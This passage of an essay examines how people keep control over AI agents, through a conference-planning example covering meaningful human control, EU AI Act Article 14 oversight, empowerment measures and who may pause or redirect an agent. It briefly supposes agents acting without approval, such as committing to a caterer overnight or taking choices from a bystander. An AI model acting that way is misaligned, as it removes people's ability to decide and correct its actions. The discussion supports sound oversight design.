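People who rarely intervene might still be in control in another sense. In response to debates about weapons that select targets without a human operator, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for this kind of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, someone must always be able to trace what the system does to at least one person who helped design or operate it and who understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

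An agent can track a person's reasons without constant supervision. Suppose the organiser has promised two participants with young children that they can leave by four o'clock. If the agent puts their sessions in the morning, it is responding to her reasons even if she never checks the timetable. Asking for her approval fifty times wouldn't make it responsive if it still scheduled them at five. She can roughly check tracking with the test from the previous section, in which she reverses a reason and sees whether the decision changes.

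Tracing is harder for her agent to satisfy. If it offers a speaker the wrong fee, the organiser knows what she meant to pay but not how the agent chose the figure, while the developer understands the software but knows nothing about the speaker. If the organiser approved the offer without reading it, the record traces it to her, but not to anyone who understood what was happening. Showing her the fee and its source document before she approves it would make it fairer to hold her accountable.

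The two conditions address who is answerable for a system more than whose goal it should serve. They refer to the reasons of both the people who design a system and those who deploy it, and these reasons may differ. A developer may have a good reason for making an agent fill in missing details with typical values. The agent could respond to that reason, and the developer could accept responsibility for it, while the organiser gradually ends up planning a conference without having meant to.

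### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stop them, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Overseers must also be able to stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the system.

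These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

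An agent that plans a workshop would not normally count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could. Article 14 would help a recruiter override the agent's rejection of an applicant, provided the applicant hadn't already taken another job. It would not by itself give her a say in which qualities the agent looks for, and she may override decisions one at a time without ever discovering that applicants' names influenced its other decisions.

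### Empowerment as a measure of open options

Some researchers want to train AI systems to keep people's options open without first working out what those people want. They use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. If A is the action and S is the state that follows, empowerment is

E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before anyone knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose between actions. If every action has a certain outcome, nothing remains uncertain once the action is known, and the formula reduces to

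E = log₂(number of distinct states the person can reach).

Suppose the organiser can still choose whether to hold a conference or a workshop, whether it lasts one day or two, and whether to film it. She can reach 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different plans, which gives her 3 bits of empowerment. If a contract fixes the format and length, she can reach two plans and has 1 bit, and if everything is fixed, she has 0 bits.

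The full formula also shows why an unreliable control gives a person less control than it seems to. If the agent obeys a switch between "conference" and "workshop" 90 percent of the time and reverses it the other 10 percent, the organiser still sees two options, but her empowerment falls from 1 bit to about 0.53. If the agent obeyed only half the time, the switch would give her no control.

Du and colleagues (2020) used this idea to train assistants in *AvE*. In one example, a robot opens more doors when it is unclear which room a person wants to enter, instead of guessing. Assistants that try to infer a goal can fail if their model of the person is wrong, and this approach avoids that weakness. Calculating empowerment takes a lot of computation, so Du and colleagues also developed a less demanding approximation and tested the approach with real users. An assistant given the person's goal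 still did better, so if the organiser has already asked for a workshop, the agent should plan it rather than keep every kind of event available.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. The assistant should complete the predictable parts and leave the real decisions to the programmer. In the study, programs written with models trained this way passed their tests at the first attempt more often than programs written with any of the alternatives. However, language models played the programmers, so the results can show that the method helps with a known task, but not that a person would use the extra freedom to choose a better goal.

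A serious objection to empowerment is that it counts every reachable state equally. Eight colours of napkin give the organiser 3 bits, and the choice between a conference and a workshop gives her only 1. An assistant that maximised empowerment could preserve her choice of napkins and give up the option of a workshop. Researchers could give more weight to the states she cares about, but then the assistant has to know what she cares about, which is the problem empowerment was meant to avoid. A partial answer is to let her name a few choices that matter, such as size and format, and count only the plans that differ in those.

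Even then, keeping a choice open doesn't ensure that the user makes it freely. In the experiments on opinionated assistants, participants could write whatever they liked, but the assistants' suggestions still changed what they wrote.

### Reasons to commit

Keeping options open also takes time and money. If the venue needs an answer by Friday and the organiser can't decide, she may lose both the theatre and the seminar room. Booking the seminar room leaves her fewer plans to choose from today, but it means there will be an event in June. Any sensible measure of her options has to cover a long enough period to include that event.

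Other people also need decisions. Twenty participants can't book trains until they have a date, and the caterer can't order food for "20 or 200". Each open plan takes attention too.

People may keep options for longer than they should. Shin and Ariely (2004) ran four experiments for *Keeping doors open* in which players earned money by clicking inside rooms on a screen. Players spent effort and money to keep options that might disappear, even ones that seemed to interest them little. According to Dan Ariely's website, a room's door shrank and eventually vanished if players stayed out of the room. Players wasted so many clicks going back to save doors that their earnings fell by 15 percent, and they continued even when switching rooms cost them a cash fee. Shin's *Three essays in marketing* reports initial evidence that players were trying to avoid losing a door, not seeking flexibility for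 its own sake.

The game resembles the organiser's situation only once she knows whether anyone would come to a workshop. Until then, keeping the conference plan may be well worth the effort. After twenty people have accepted, the plan is much more like a door to a room she no longer needs.

She can estimate whether an option is worth its price. Suppose the theatre charges £50 a week for a provisional hold, and the hold would save her £600 if she returned to the conference. Another week's hold is worth the fee only if the chance that she returns that week is above 50 ÷ 600, or one in 12. The chance might be higher than that before she has any replies about the workshop, but it is probably much lower after twenty acceptances.

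Branches of a conversation take up almost no storage, so software need not make the organiser feel she is about to lose one. A warning such as "this branch will expire in three days" could lead her to reopen an idea she had sensibly abandoned. Moving old branches to an archive where she can find them later would be better. Countdowns are useful for things that do expire, such as the right to a refund on a deposit.

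### Deciding when a goal is settled

The agent has read the venue's terms and the caterer's deadlines, so it can often predict better than the organiser when changing a decision will become expensive. But it shouldn't treat her silence as agreement, because she may not have read the plan. It could ask, "The caterer needs a number by Friday, and changing it later costs £15 a head. Shall I treat 20 as settled?" She then decides knowing the cost, instead of finding out later that the agent has already committed.

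This is harder in teams. Suppose a co-organiser who deals with the sponsors tells the same agent to plan for 200. If the agent follows the latest instruction, whoever typed last sets the goal, but if it always follows the organiser, it may ignore a colleague who knows that the sponsors will withdraw. The agent can point out the conflict and explain the drawbacks of each choice, but the people involved have to decide whose instruction counts.

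Helping one person can also take choices away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studied assistants that help one user while a bystander acts in the same environment. In one case, the bystander's actions affected the outcome when there was no assistance, but not once the assistant was helping the user. The organiser's agent could do this to her colleague by signing with a caterer overnight. The agent would look efficient to her, but if he asked for a different caterer in the morning, it would make no difference.

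A team could deal with this by agreeing who will make each decision before the agent starts. The person responsible for the event's purpose might choose between a conference and a workshop, while the colleague who has to find the money sets the spending limit. People who would have to spend money or do extra work because of a late change should have a say in when the decision becomes final. Consulting everyone about everything would be slow, and a team of two may need only a short conversation.

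The shared plan should then record who settled each important decision, why, and what would reopen it. For example, the team might agree to reconsider the workshop if fewer than 12 people have accepted by March 1. This protects colleagues from a sudden change of mind and gives the organiser a legitimate way to revisit the decision if the plan isn't working.

More people should be able to stop the agent than to redirect it. If the co-organiser sees that it is about to email the sponsors the wrong figure, he should be able to pause it immediately, even if he doesn't own the decision about numbers. A mistaken pause may delay the team by an hour, and the owner can restart the work. If the co-organiser could also change the figure from 20 to 200 without asking, the agent might book another theatre before anybody else noticed.
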